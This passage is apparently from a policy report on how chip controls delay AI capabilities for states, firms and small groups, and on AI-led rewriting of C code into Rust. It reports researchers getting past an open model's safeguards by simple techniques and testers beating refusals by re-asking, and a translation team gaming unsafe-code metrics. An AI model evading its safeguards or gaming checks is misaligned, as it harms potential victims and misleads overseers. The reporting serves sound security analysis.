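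### Why the lead might shrink

Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue in a working paper, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, that the leaders' extra spending will eventually buy them very little. They compare two developers that each start with $1,000, in an argument summarised in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026). One raises its spending 3.6-fold every year, while the other, the "meek" one, never spends more than $1,000. Both benefit from better chips and from algorithmic improvements that double the effect of their compute about every eight months.

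The result depends on the shape of the scaling laws. The authors use a type in which a model's prediction error, or loss, approaches a floor:

L = E + aC<sup>−α</sup>

Here E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. If everyone's effective compute grows by a factor of g a year and the leader's spending grows by a further factor of s, the difference in loss after t years is proportional to

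g<sup>−αt</sup> − (gs)<sup>−αt</sup>

The difference in loss starts at zero, rises while the leader pulls ahead, and then falls towards zero as both developers approach the floor. With g = 4, s = 3.6 and an exponent α of 0.15, chosen here for illustration, the difference peaks after 3.4 years. By the tenth year the leader is spending about $366 million for every $1,000 its rival spends, and the difference in loss is less than half its peak.

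The mathematics is sound, but it measures the lead in terms of loss, which predicts particular skills poorly, so a small difference in loss can matter a great deal. The MIT researchers accept that a slight advantage could be decisive in adversarial settings, which would include a contest between an attacker and a defender. They are also unsure whether their model holds for AI systems that learn from synthetic data or from data selected during training, since such systems could go beyond imitating people.

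The dispute matters for what the leaders can still do once a capability fits under a cap. If the MIT researchers are right, a government cannot count on the best models staying far ahead of the ones it failed to control. The dispute doesn't change when the capability fits under the cap, because that depends only on the access effect.

### OpenAI's record of falling loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI's chief scientist published in November 2026, reports the log-perplexity of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is a measure of loss that is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. OpenAI tested the models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training.

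Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under a fixed scaling law, steady growth in compute would make log-perplexity fall more slowly each year, so OpenAI must have been adding compute faster, improving its methods faster, or both.

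A cap on compute would have prevented a fall in loss that came from bigger training runs, but would have done much less about one that came from better methods. Loss figures alone are not enough to tell the two apart. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up numbers to illustrate a calculation that would separate them. A company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2025 and a better one with 3×10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. From its older models, it estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match the new model. This tenfold gain is a factor of 3 from added compute multiplied by a factor of 3.3 from better methods. To do the same calculation for OpenAI's models, outsiders would need the compute used in each run and a scaling curve for the older methods.

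Both causes plausibly contributed to the drop. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its initial training for two years. On this account, OpenAI then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing power it already had for a series of larger runs. The comment is speculative, but it fits a remark by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that a model from about March 2026 brought together two years of research. If this account is right, the sevenfold speed-up is partly a one-off, and extending the steeper line far into the future would be a mistake.

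The measurements are also open to doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces, which can shift the scores, but he thinks the speed-up is probably real. The measure also misses much of the progress in AI. On his reading of the data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from work after the initial training, especially from teaching models to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

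GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the same effect across open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal loss, capability still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (range 35% to 75%). Estimates of g based on loss therefore miss much of the progress, and the compute needed for a real skill probably falls faster than those estimates imply.

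Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's loss record and sets out drawbacks of such a limit. Lorica describes two of them: companies would try to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. A cap on compute would create similar incentives. By making efficiency more valuable, it could raise g, which determines how long the cap lasts.

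### Do efficiency gains themselves need large compute?

A cap would last longer if developers needed a lot of compute to discover better methods or to benefit from them. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) separates methods that help at any size from compute-dependent methods, which do little for small models or even harm them. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, is compute-dependent. Researchers tested it mainly on small models in 2019 and saw little benefit, but it became important as models grew.

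Josephson's team added three methods that work at any size to a model with 165 million parameters, and the model reached the same loss with 3.5 times less compute. In the literature the team reviewed, compute-dependent methods brought gains of 10- to 50-fold or more, and Josephson suggests that they account for perhaps 99% of all gains so far. But nearly all of the compute-dependent gains came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and its derivatives. One very successful invention is a weak basis for predicting where the next gains will come from, and the team ran its own tests at only one small scale.

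Many newer methods have not been tested in this way. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* makes this objection to a related study by Gundlach and colleagues, which tested six mostly older techniques. The comment lists more than a dozen others that DeepSeek and the Chinese developer Moonshot have used, including designs that use only a small part of the model for each piece of text.

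Export controls did not stop DeepSeek from becoming far more efficient at training models. The final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which Nvidia had weakened for China, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on the more powerful H100. But Josephson notes that the methods that helped most depended on having a lot of compute, and DeepSeek still had enough chips to use them.

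Even a published method may help an actor under a cap less than it helps the leaders. Davidson gives an example, again with made-up numbers, of a design that cuts the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations but by a factor of 4 in one of 10<sup>25</sup>. If half of the usual progress, measured in logarithms, came from such designs, g would be 1.7 for a capped actor and 3 for the leaders, and a thousandfold gap would take 12.6 years to close.

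Davidson thinks the distortion in companies' own figures is small, because they probably measure progress every few months, and compute does not grow much in that time. In his example, testing the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale lowers the yearly gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. That would still extend the window for a thousandfold gap from 5.7 years to 7.5. The yearly gain would probably shrink further for an actor with a thousandth of the leaders' compute, since Davidson's correction covers only a threefold difference in scale.

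Better data may help an actor under a compute cap more than one without a cap. Patel and Han found that it accounted for most of the gains in their small models, and they suspect it matters less in large ones, which have enough capacity to learn from poor data as well as good. Carefully filtered datasets are also free to download.

Discovering new methods takes much less compute than training a frontier model. Magic's largest run with its current recipe used 1.6×10<sup>24</sup> operations, about 1/300 of Grok 4's, and cost around $4 million. The company found that many changes that improve tiny models don't help big ones, so it tests each idea on three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute and keeps the ideas that look likely to help at scale. Muon, a training method now used in large Chinese models, came out of a public contest to train a small model quickly on eight H100s. Josephson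 counters that "small" experiments at the leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. A cap would slow research considerably if it were low enough to rule those out, but not if it left an actor a few hundred chips.

Export controls on a single country leave developers elsewhere free to find new methods, and the restricted country can copy whatever they publish. A worldwide cap on compute would slow the discovery of new methods. Josephson expects hardware controls to slow progress without stopping it, which seems right for both export controls and a worldwide cap.

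AI systems that do research could raise g further. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that much past progress on data came from the kind of trial and error that automated researchers could do. Those researchers would need chips too, so the companies with the most chips would benefit first, and an actor under a cap would benefit when the new methods leaked or someone published them. If g rose from 3 to 10 after three years, a government that expected a thousandfold gap to last 6.3 years would find that the capability fit under the cap after a total of 4.6 years.

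## Why does the window close at different times for states, companies and small groups?

Chip controls hold different actors back for very different lengths of time. An actor that has to train a dangerous model itself may wait years for enough compute. One that can copy someone else's model waits less, and one that only wants to run a published model needs little more than a rented server. China will probably be short of advanced chips into the 2030s. Yet in April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated software attacks on its own, and by September anyone could download a Chinese model with similar capabilities.

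### What each actor has to do

A rival state that wants to keep up with the United States needs chips in bulk, both to train frontier models and to run them for its armed forces, companies and AI researchers. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. But the Chinese government needs only one good model to get a particular capability, and Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models in the world. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how even countries without AI chips can download smaller models, run them on ordinary servers and adapt them to their needs.

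For a company outside the leading group, the constraint depends on where it is. A European start-up can legally buy or rent any chip it can pay for, so its constraint is money. A Chinese developer may be able to train a good model but lack the chips to serve it. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Moonshot still planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which would let companies with more chips run the model. Krywko thinks this makes commercial sense for Moonshot. If he is right, a shortage of chips gives a developer a reason to release its weights, and export controls on China may let criminal gangs download the model sooner, though one company's behaviour is thin evidence for this.

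A small criminal or terrorist group only needs to run a model that is good enough. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights). Stored at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes and fit in the memory of five Nvidia B300s. A group can rent five B300s for a few days without triggering any export rule on large shipments.

The developer's safeguards do not help much either. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the Chinese model with skills like Mythos Preview's, in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports much the same experience with two earlier open models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models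 on Cyber?* Its testers handled refusals from DeepSeek's model by asking again.

| Actor | What it needs | Binding constraint | Main way round it | Estimated window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state (China) | To train frontier models and run them in bulk | Number of advanced chips | Domestic chips, with help from smuggling and renting abroad | Into the 2030s for computing on the American scale; about 4–7 months for a given hacking skill |
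| Company outside the leading group | To train or adapt a model, then serve customers | Money, or chips if it is under controls | Open weights, distillation, rented chips | About 3–7 months by copying; 2–6 years by training alone |
| Small criminal or terrorist group | To run a model | Whether anyone has released or leaked a good enough one | Downloading it | About 4–7 months on a rented server; perhaps 6–12 months or more on one gaming card |

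These figures are rough. The 2–6 year estimate is based on the assumptions that a company has between a tenth and a thousandth of the compute a capability first required, and that the compute required falls by two-thirds each year. The figures in months come from the measured lag of open-weight models.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight (downloadable) models are about three months behind closed models on general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

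Open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October. The leading open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Still, Fasano and colleagues slightly overstated GLM-5.3's ability if they meant that it had fully caught up with Mythos Preview.

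Some of the difference between three months and six or seven comes from comparing different models. Before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). So the best open model overall was probably not the best at hacking. Someone with the weights and some computing power might be able to train the skill back in.

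The result also depends on which hacking skill the test measures. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 found slightly more software flaws than Anthropic's later Mythos 5 on one test, 84.5% against 83.8%. In a timed test of building attacks, it completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. AISI found a similar pattern with the previous version, GLM-5.2, which was four months behind on short, separate tasks and almost seven months behind on long attacks against simulated networks. AISI treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. But an attacker has to complete every step of an attack, so the longer lag is probably more relevant.

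Open models can be less far behind closed models at hacking than at other things. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found this with GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026. Its overall ability matched that of a closed model from December 2025, and its hacking ability matched that of one from February 2026.

Open models seem less far behind on public tests than on private ones. Ihle (2026), in *How far behind are open models?*, compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months when the questions were public, but eight to ten months when they were secret. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident. Raschka's figure of three months may therefore understate the lag on work that resembles no published test.

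The measured lag between open and closed models also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. A month later it was 93 days behind, and the figure will keep growing until a better open model appears. Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over time, and put the general lag at four months for January to May 2026. All these measures compare open models with closed ones that outsiders could test. If a laboratory demonstrates a capability internally and keeps it quiet for three months, the window is three months longer, but only people who know about the demonstration can use the extra time.

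For planning against AI-assisted hacking, a window of about four to seven months seems reasonable. A newsletter on Lawfare argued in June 2026 that open models had already made the debate over access to Mythos moot. That claim was about three months premature, because GLM-5.2 could not yet do what Mythos Preview did. Three months is useful to a company patching its software, but not to a hospital that first has to hire someone to do it.

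AISI reports that the lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. It may be shrinking, but AISI made its comparison before any open model had matched the big jump in hacking ability in April 2026, and Epoch AI's longer figure comes from after that jump. A few more releases would settle whether the lag is shrinking.

### When does a gaming card suffice?

A group that runs a model on its own computer leaves no server-rental payment records and doesn't depend on a company that can cut it off. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that one top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024.

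The estimate may be out of date, and the lag could now be shorter or longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its findings, has nothing newer on gaming cards. The estimate is based on small models with up to about 33 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has about 85 times as many and would need more than 40 such cards just to hold its weights. To get the same skill on a single card, someone has to make a much smaller model. Epoch AI also thinks that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Nobody has published a comparable figure for hacking.

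### Ways round a chip limit

Renting chips abroad is the simplest way to get access to them. With a thousand rented chips like the ones DeepSeek used, a company could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 model in just under four months. A cloud company would very likely notice a customer of that size, and the American rule of November 2026 would apply if the customer were Chinese. A customer who wants eight chips for a weekend is hard to pick out because thousands of others rent in the same way.

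Chip smuggling is larger in scale than some people assume. Suppose the 100,000 or more advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 were all as fast as an H100. Running together at 40% of their rated speed, they could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five months. Those chips are probably spread among many buyers, few of whom could assemble such a cluster. Smuggling on that scale can still support one or two serious developers, but not a whole country's AI industry, and small groups don't need smuggled chips.

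Distillation lets a developer avoid the work of making a strong model, as well as some of the computing. The developer sends many questions to a stronger model, saves the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a version of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its much larger R1 model. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's version scores 62% on GPQA-Diamond, while Alibaba's own version from four months earlier scores 47%.

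The examples are cheap. Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model, costs $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, twice the $10 price of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). At that price, 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $80,000. Chip controls don't stop this, because the developer is buying answers produced on the American company's own chips.

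In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, TNW reports. Chinese officials had defended the practice in talks that July as a standard technique, according to Reuters. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build a competitor. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, which seems likelier given how much DeepSeek's own methods reduced the cost of training.

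Stealing a model's weights saves the whole cost of training. A model like Kimi K3 is 1.4 terabytes, which would take about three hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. There is no good public estimate of how often such thefts succeed. Theft suits states best, because security that stops criminals may not stop an intelligence service, and because a state has the chips to make full use of the stolen model. But a thief or a disgruntled employee can also put the weights online. Someone did this with Meta's first Llama model in March 2023, about a week after Meta offered it to selected researchers.

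### What happens when an actor has several routes

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a simple way to combine these routes. Suppose each route i has a constant chance λ<sub>i</sub> per year of delivering the capability, independently of the others. The actor uses whichever comes through first, and its expected wait in years is

E[T] = 1 / (λ<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> + …)

In an invented example, a state would wait an average of four years to steal a capability, two years to train a model with it, and six months for somebody to release one. If these routes are independent and have constant yearly rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 2, the expected wait until the first one succeeds is 1/2.75 years, or 4.4 months. If chip controls doubled the time the state needs for training, the expected wait would rise to 4.8 months.

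| Invented case | Expected wait without controls | Expected wait with controls | Gain from controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| State, when companies release weights | 4.4 months | 4.8 months | Under two weeks |
| State, when nobody releases weights | 16 months | 24 months | 8 months |
| Small group that can only download | 6 months | 6 months | None |

Chip controls alone do little to delay a fixed capability, because they slow one route to it while a much faster one stays open.

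The formula underestimates the controls in one respect. It treats the routes as independent, but controls that slow Moonshot and Z.ai would also delay the models they release. It is hard to say how long that delay would be, since Chinese open models stayed within a few months of the frontier through four years of controls on advanced chips. A shortage of chips also gives a company an incentive to publish its weights, which works against the controls.

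Commey focuses mainly on who gains from a release. If a sophisticated adversary obtains substitutes at his illustrative rate of 0.95 a year, it has a 39% chance of still lacking one after a year (e<sup>−0.95</sup> ≈ 0.39). A release gives it something new only in that case. A small group with no other route gains the full value of the model. Withholding weights therefore delays the small group more than a state, even though the state is more capable.

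Chip controls mainly bind actors that need many chips. They can keep a state from computing on the American scale for years, but a small group can wait for the next model release. A government worried about terrorists should therefore pay at least as much attention to what developers publish and how well they guard their models as to who buys chips.

### How much can a small group do with one model?

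The best reason to think that chips still matter after a dangerous model becomes public is that running the model takes compute. An attack that uses thousands of AI agents takes thousands of times as much compute as one that uses a single agent. A state with 100,000 chips has enough to fill 12,500 eight-chip servers, so it can run far more copies of the model than a group with one such server.

Prices in 2026 give an idea of the limit. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. A gang with $100,000 could pay for about 100 such attacks or 2,200 attempts on a network. Many of the network attempts would fail, since GLM-5.2 tended to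 stall about a third of the way through AISI's 32-step attack even though nobody was defending the network.

A shortage of compute constrains a small group most when it has to attack each victim separately. To break into a thousand hospitals, a gang has to explore a thousand different networks and pay for the computing each time, though the ransom from the first few might cover the rest. An attack on Firefox can work against anyone still using the vulnerable version, so the gang pays for the computing only once. An engineered biological virus spreads almost entirely without computers. A shortage of compute is therefore less of an obstacle to small groups in some of the attacks that people fear most.

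Falling prices will also relax the limit. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, the $1,000 attack on Firefox would cost about $110 a year later and $12 the year after that.

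## Can AI rewrite old software quickly enough to make it safe?

AI can now translate a large program into a safer programming language in a few weeks, while a team of engineers might need a year. Checking the result and getting people to use it still take much longer. Defenders may have only four to seven months between when a closed model first shows a hacking skill and when a model that anyone can download has it too. In that time they could replace some of the most exposed code, such as the parts that read images or network messages, but nowhere near all the old software that matters. Most of the work would have to start before the dangerous model exists.

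### What a memory error is

Programmers wrote much of the world's basic software in C or its descendant C++, which leave it to the programmer to keep track of the computer's memory. This C fragment stores four temperature readings and a door code:

```c
int readings[4] = {12, 15, 11, 14};
int door_code = 4821;

int reading(int i) { return readings[i]; }
```

C counts from zero, so the four readings are numbered 0 to 3. The code doesn't check the number, so `reading(4)` fetches whatever lies just past the end of the list, which may be the door code. An attacker who can choose the number can read private data. A similar mistake when a program writes to memory can let an attacker change the program's data or take control of the program.

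The same function in Rust, a newer language, looks much the same:

```rust
const READINGS: [i32; 4] = [12, 15, 11, 14];

fn reading(i: usize) -> i32 { READINGS[i] }
```

Here `reading(4)` stops the program with an error. If a programmer writes `READINGS[4]` directly, the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects it. The compiler also rejects code that uses a piece of memory after releasing it, another common mistake in C. Java and Python prevent these errors too, but they manage memory while the program runs, which slows it down. Rust does most of its checking before the program runs, so it is about as fast as C and suits operating systems and embedded controllers.

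### How many flaws would Rust prevent?

In 2019 Microsoft reported that about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year were memory errors. A year later, Google's Chrome team found about the same share among the serious security flaws in its browser.

Google's Android operating system has the best record of the effects of changing programming language. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors took six years to fall from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24%, then fell below 20% in 2025. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). But Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in Rust and left most of the old code alone, so Android is good evidence for Rust but weaker evidence for mass translation.

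Vander Stoep also reports that Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust had one known memory flaw, which Google caught before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. One flaw is a tiny sample, but if five more were still hidden, the rate would be 1.2 per million, over 800 times lower than for C and C++. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. This is a stronger objection to the comparison, but it could hardly explain a gap this large.

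The share of flaws that Rust would prevent varies a lot between programs. Stenberg (2026), in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities that year in curl, the file-transfer program he leads, and judged that a memory-safe language would have prevented 14 of them, or 17%. He opposes rewriting curl, but his count is a useful warning that some old C programs have been tested so much for memory errors that most of their remaining flaws are of other kinds.

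### DARPA's TRACTOR programme

Wallach (2026), who has managed work on this problem at DARPA, the American defence research agency, says a full rewrite of old C software is too expensive today. DARPA set up TRACTOR, short for Translating All C to Rust, to automate the work. The programme aims to produce Rust as good as a skilled programmer would write, according to DARPA's *TRACTOR* page. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) reports that one team of four universities received $5 million to combine AI translation with mathematical proof.

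MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the translators independently. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the laboratory scores them on correctness, safety, style and speed, using some programs that the teams have never seen. The first set of tests mostly contains C that fits Rust's rules fairly easily. The second adds harder features, such as memory that one part of a program requests and another releases, but still leaves out programs that do several things at once. The largest project so far, a modified version of the software library libgit2, has about 100,000 lines.

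The laboratory reported the teams' combined results on the first set, so outsiders can't compare them program by program, as *ORBIT* (2026) notes. Okhravi and colleagues call full automation an aspiration and expect people will still have to make some decisions.

### From C to Rust, step by step

A translator must first work out what the C code is meant to do. A C function may receive a memory address with nothing to show whether it leads to one number or a thousand, or which part of the program should release the memory afterwards. The translator needs to know both to write the Rust version. Some C code also has "undefined behaviour", which means the language standard places no limit on what the program may do. The translator must then choose between copying what the compiled program happens to do and correcting it. TRACTOR's evaluators treat the compiled program as the reference, but for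 now they exclude inputs known to trigger undefined behaviour from the automatic scores.

The translation can follow fixed rules or use AI. *AdaTrans* (2026) compared tools on 104 problems, and the rule-based c2rust produced correct programs for 96% of them. But c2rust translates C's operations one by one, so it keeps their dangers. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes its output as unsafe and very wordy. The AdaTrans tool, which uses AI to repair a draft until it compiles, solved only 81% of the problems, but just over 1% of its files contained unsafe code.

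Unsafe code is hard to remove. Rust lets programmers mark a block as `unsafe` and do things in it that the compiler cannot verify. A setting can forbid such blocks, but a Rust library that replaces a C one has to accept memory addresses from C, which requires some unsafe code. Translators can also game measures of how much unsafe code remains. One TRACTOR team produced a safe function and an unsafe wrapper that did the same work without calling the safe function.

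The next step is to test whether the old and new programs behave alike, usually by running both on the same inputs. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, November 2026) did this for the published output of 11 AI translators and found faulty translations from all 11. Of the 160 defects it found, 93 caused wrong answers or crashes on ordinary inputs. One translated function returned 9 where the original returned 15. A translated version of the Unix command `tail` printed the last three lines of a file when asked for the last three bytes.

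The translators' own checks had passed 86 faulty translations. In 81 of these cases, the published check had never compared the programs on an input that would expose the fault. The fault rate was 16% for one system (48 of 305 functions) and 2% for another (6 of 286). The true rates are probably higher, because when Hassnain planted errors, the new tests caught between 20% and 91% of them, depending on the system. At least one translator used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but confirming that would require better checks.

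A proof can cover inputs that nobody thought to test. Klaus (2026), in *Hardening Linux's C Code*, describes an attempt by the company Runtime Verification on one small part of Linux, the code that reads a video device's description of itself. It had a memory flaw in 2008 and another of the same kind in 2024, which became part of a method for unlocking phones. The team went through four stages:

1. They copied the code out of Linux so that it could run alone.
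2. They rewrote it in safe Rust.
3. They ran both versions on generated inputs. After they had fixed one mismatch, 54,019 runs produced no differences.
4. They used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to show that the Rust version never has undefined behaviour. They also proved that the miscounting behind the 2024 flaw cannot recur.

AI systems helped at every stage, and one of them found a counterexample to a statement that the team had thought obviously true. But by August the team had not finished proving that the new code never stops with an error on valid input. A proof also covers only the property that someone has stated. All this work was for a single component, although the tools and methods should make the next one take less work.

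Deployment can fail even if the translation is perfect. Two groups published Rust versions of curl in 2026. During the three weeks or so that one group spent on its version, the original project merged over 300 changes, including about 200 bug fixes. Somebody has to keep translating such changes, answer bug reports and persuade users to switch. Linux distributions can make the switch for their users. Ubuntu 26.10 uses Rust versions of the basic commands for copying, moving and deleting files, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026).

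### The large rewrites of 2026

The largest AI-led rewrite with detailed public figures is that of Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Bun was originally written in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved it to Rust using an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so the account is not independent, though the code is public.

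| | Bun | curl (unofficial version) |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | 535,496 lines of Zig | 185,000 lines of C |
| New code | About 780,000 lines of Rust | 340,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days | Just over three weeks |
| Cost of AI use | About $165,000 | $8,600, according to its makers |
| Cost per old line | 31 cents | 5 cents |
| Known problems | 19 new faults, since fixed | Lacks about 200 newer bug fixes |

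Sumner spent three hours agreeing rules with Claude for turning Zig patterns into Rust ones. He then had it work out how long each piece of data must stay in memory, and tried the process on three files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and two others, which saw only the code, looked for reasons it might be wrong. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the first draft took about two days and did not compile. Most of the remaining time went on fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests.

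Users received the Rust version about a month later. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has run on it since 17 June, and "barely anyone noticed", according to Willison (2026). By Sumner's count, the new version fixes 128 old bugs. About 4% of the new code is inside unsafe blocks, similar to the share in Android's Rust. Much of that is single lines that deal with C or C++ libraries, which the rewrite left in place.

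Bun was an unusually good candidate because it had about 60,000 tests that did not depend on the program's language, and Sumner had written the original. Gergely thinks such a rewrite needs both a very good test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code. curl also has thousands of tests, and Stenberg points out that AI models have trained on its code for years. Google used AI to help rewrite giflib, a C library for reading images, without slowing it down, but InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the translation needed continuing human oversight.

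A research group at Microsoft aims to rewrite a million lines of code per engineer per month. SoftwareSeni stresses that this is a research goal, not yet shown at scale, and not a plan to rewrite Windows. Bun's rewrite went faster, at 1.5 million lines a month, if we count only the time until the code was merged, but the rate falls to about 360,000 if we count the time until users had it.

### The Great Refactor and the cost of full coverage

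*The Great Refactor* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), proposes a non-profit organisation to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code before 2030. It would cost about $100 million over five years, or about a dollar a line, with government paying $50–75 million and industry much of the rest. The organisation would choose widely used libraries with few maintainers, check the translations, and help maintainers and users switch to them.

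IFP estimates savings of about $2 billion. It assumes that a flaw costs $3,000 to fix, attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, and each exploited flaw costs $4.8 million. Preventing a flaw therefore saves $27,000 on average (3,000 + 0.005 × 4,800,000). Savings of $2 billion would require about 74,000 memory flaws in 100 million lines, or 740 per million, which is not far below Android's historical figure for C and C++. The estimate would be much too high for a library as well tested as curl. It could be too low if AI lets attackers exploit more than 0.5% of flaws.

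The budget looks plausible if the code has good tests. About $70 million would pay for expert staff, enough for 280 person-years at an assumed $250,000 a year. Each engineer would have to handle about 360,000 lines of original code a year, roughly two-thirds the size of Bun. They would not have time to read all of the Rust version, which would be about 50% longer. At 200 lines an hour, that would take 2,700 hours, more than a working year.

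One hundred million lines would also not cover everything. Hurley (2024) cites a finding that about 89 of 172 critical open-source projects (52%) contain memory-unsafe code. Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* says the modern world runs on "hundreds of millions of lines" of memory-unsafe code. There is no agreed list of critical software, so the right-hand column below uses 500 million lines as a round guess.

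| | 100 million lines | 500 million lines |
|---|---|---|
| AI use, at 5 to 31 cents a line | $5–31 million | $23–154 million |
| Staff, if every project goes like Bun | 23 person-years | 115 person-years |
| Staff, if someone reads every new line | 470 person-years | 2,300 person-years |

The Bun row assumes that one engineer takes 45 days per 535,496 lines, counted from the start of the work to its use in Claude Code. This is optimistic because it leaves out Sumner's colleagues and the years they had spent on tests. The bottom row assumes 200 lines an hour, 1,600 hours a year, and Rust versions 50% longer than the originals. Neither row includes writing missing tests, proving anything or persuading people to switch.

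Even the largest total, about $740 million for AI use and reading, is small next to the cost of major cyberattacks. Time is a harder limit than money, because a team of 300 engineers would need almost eight years to read the translations of 500 million old lines. In six months they could read the translations of 32 million, about a third of IFP's target, if they were already hired and trained.

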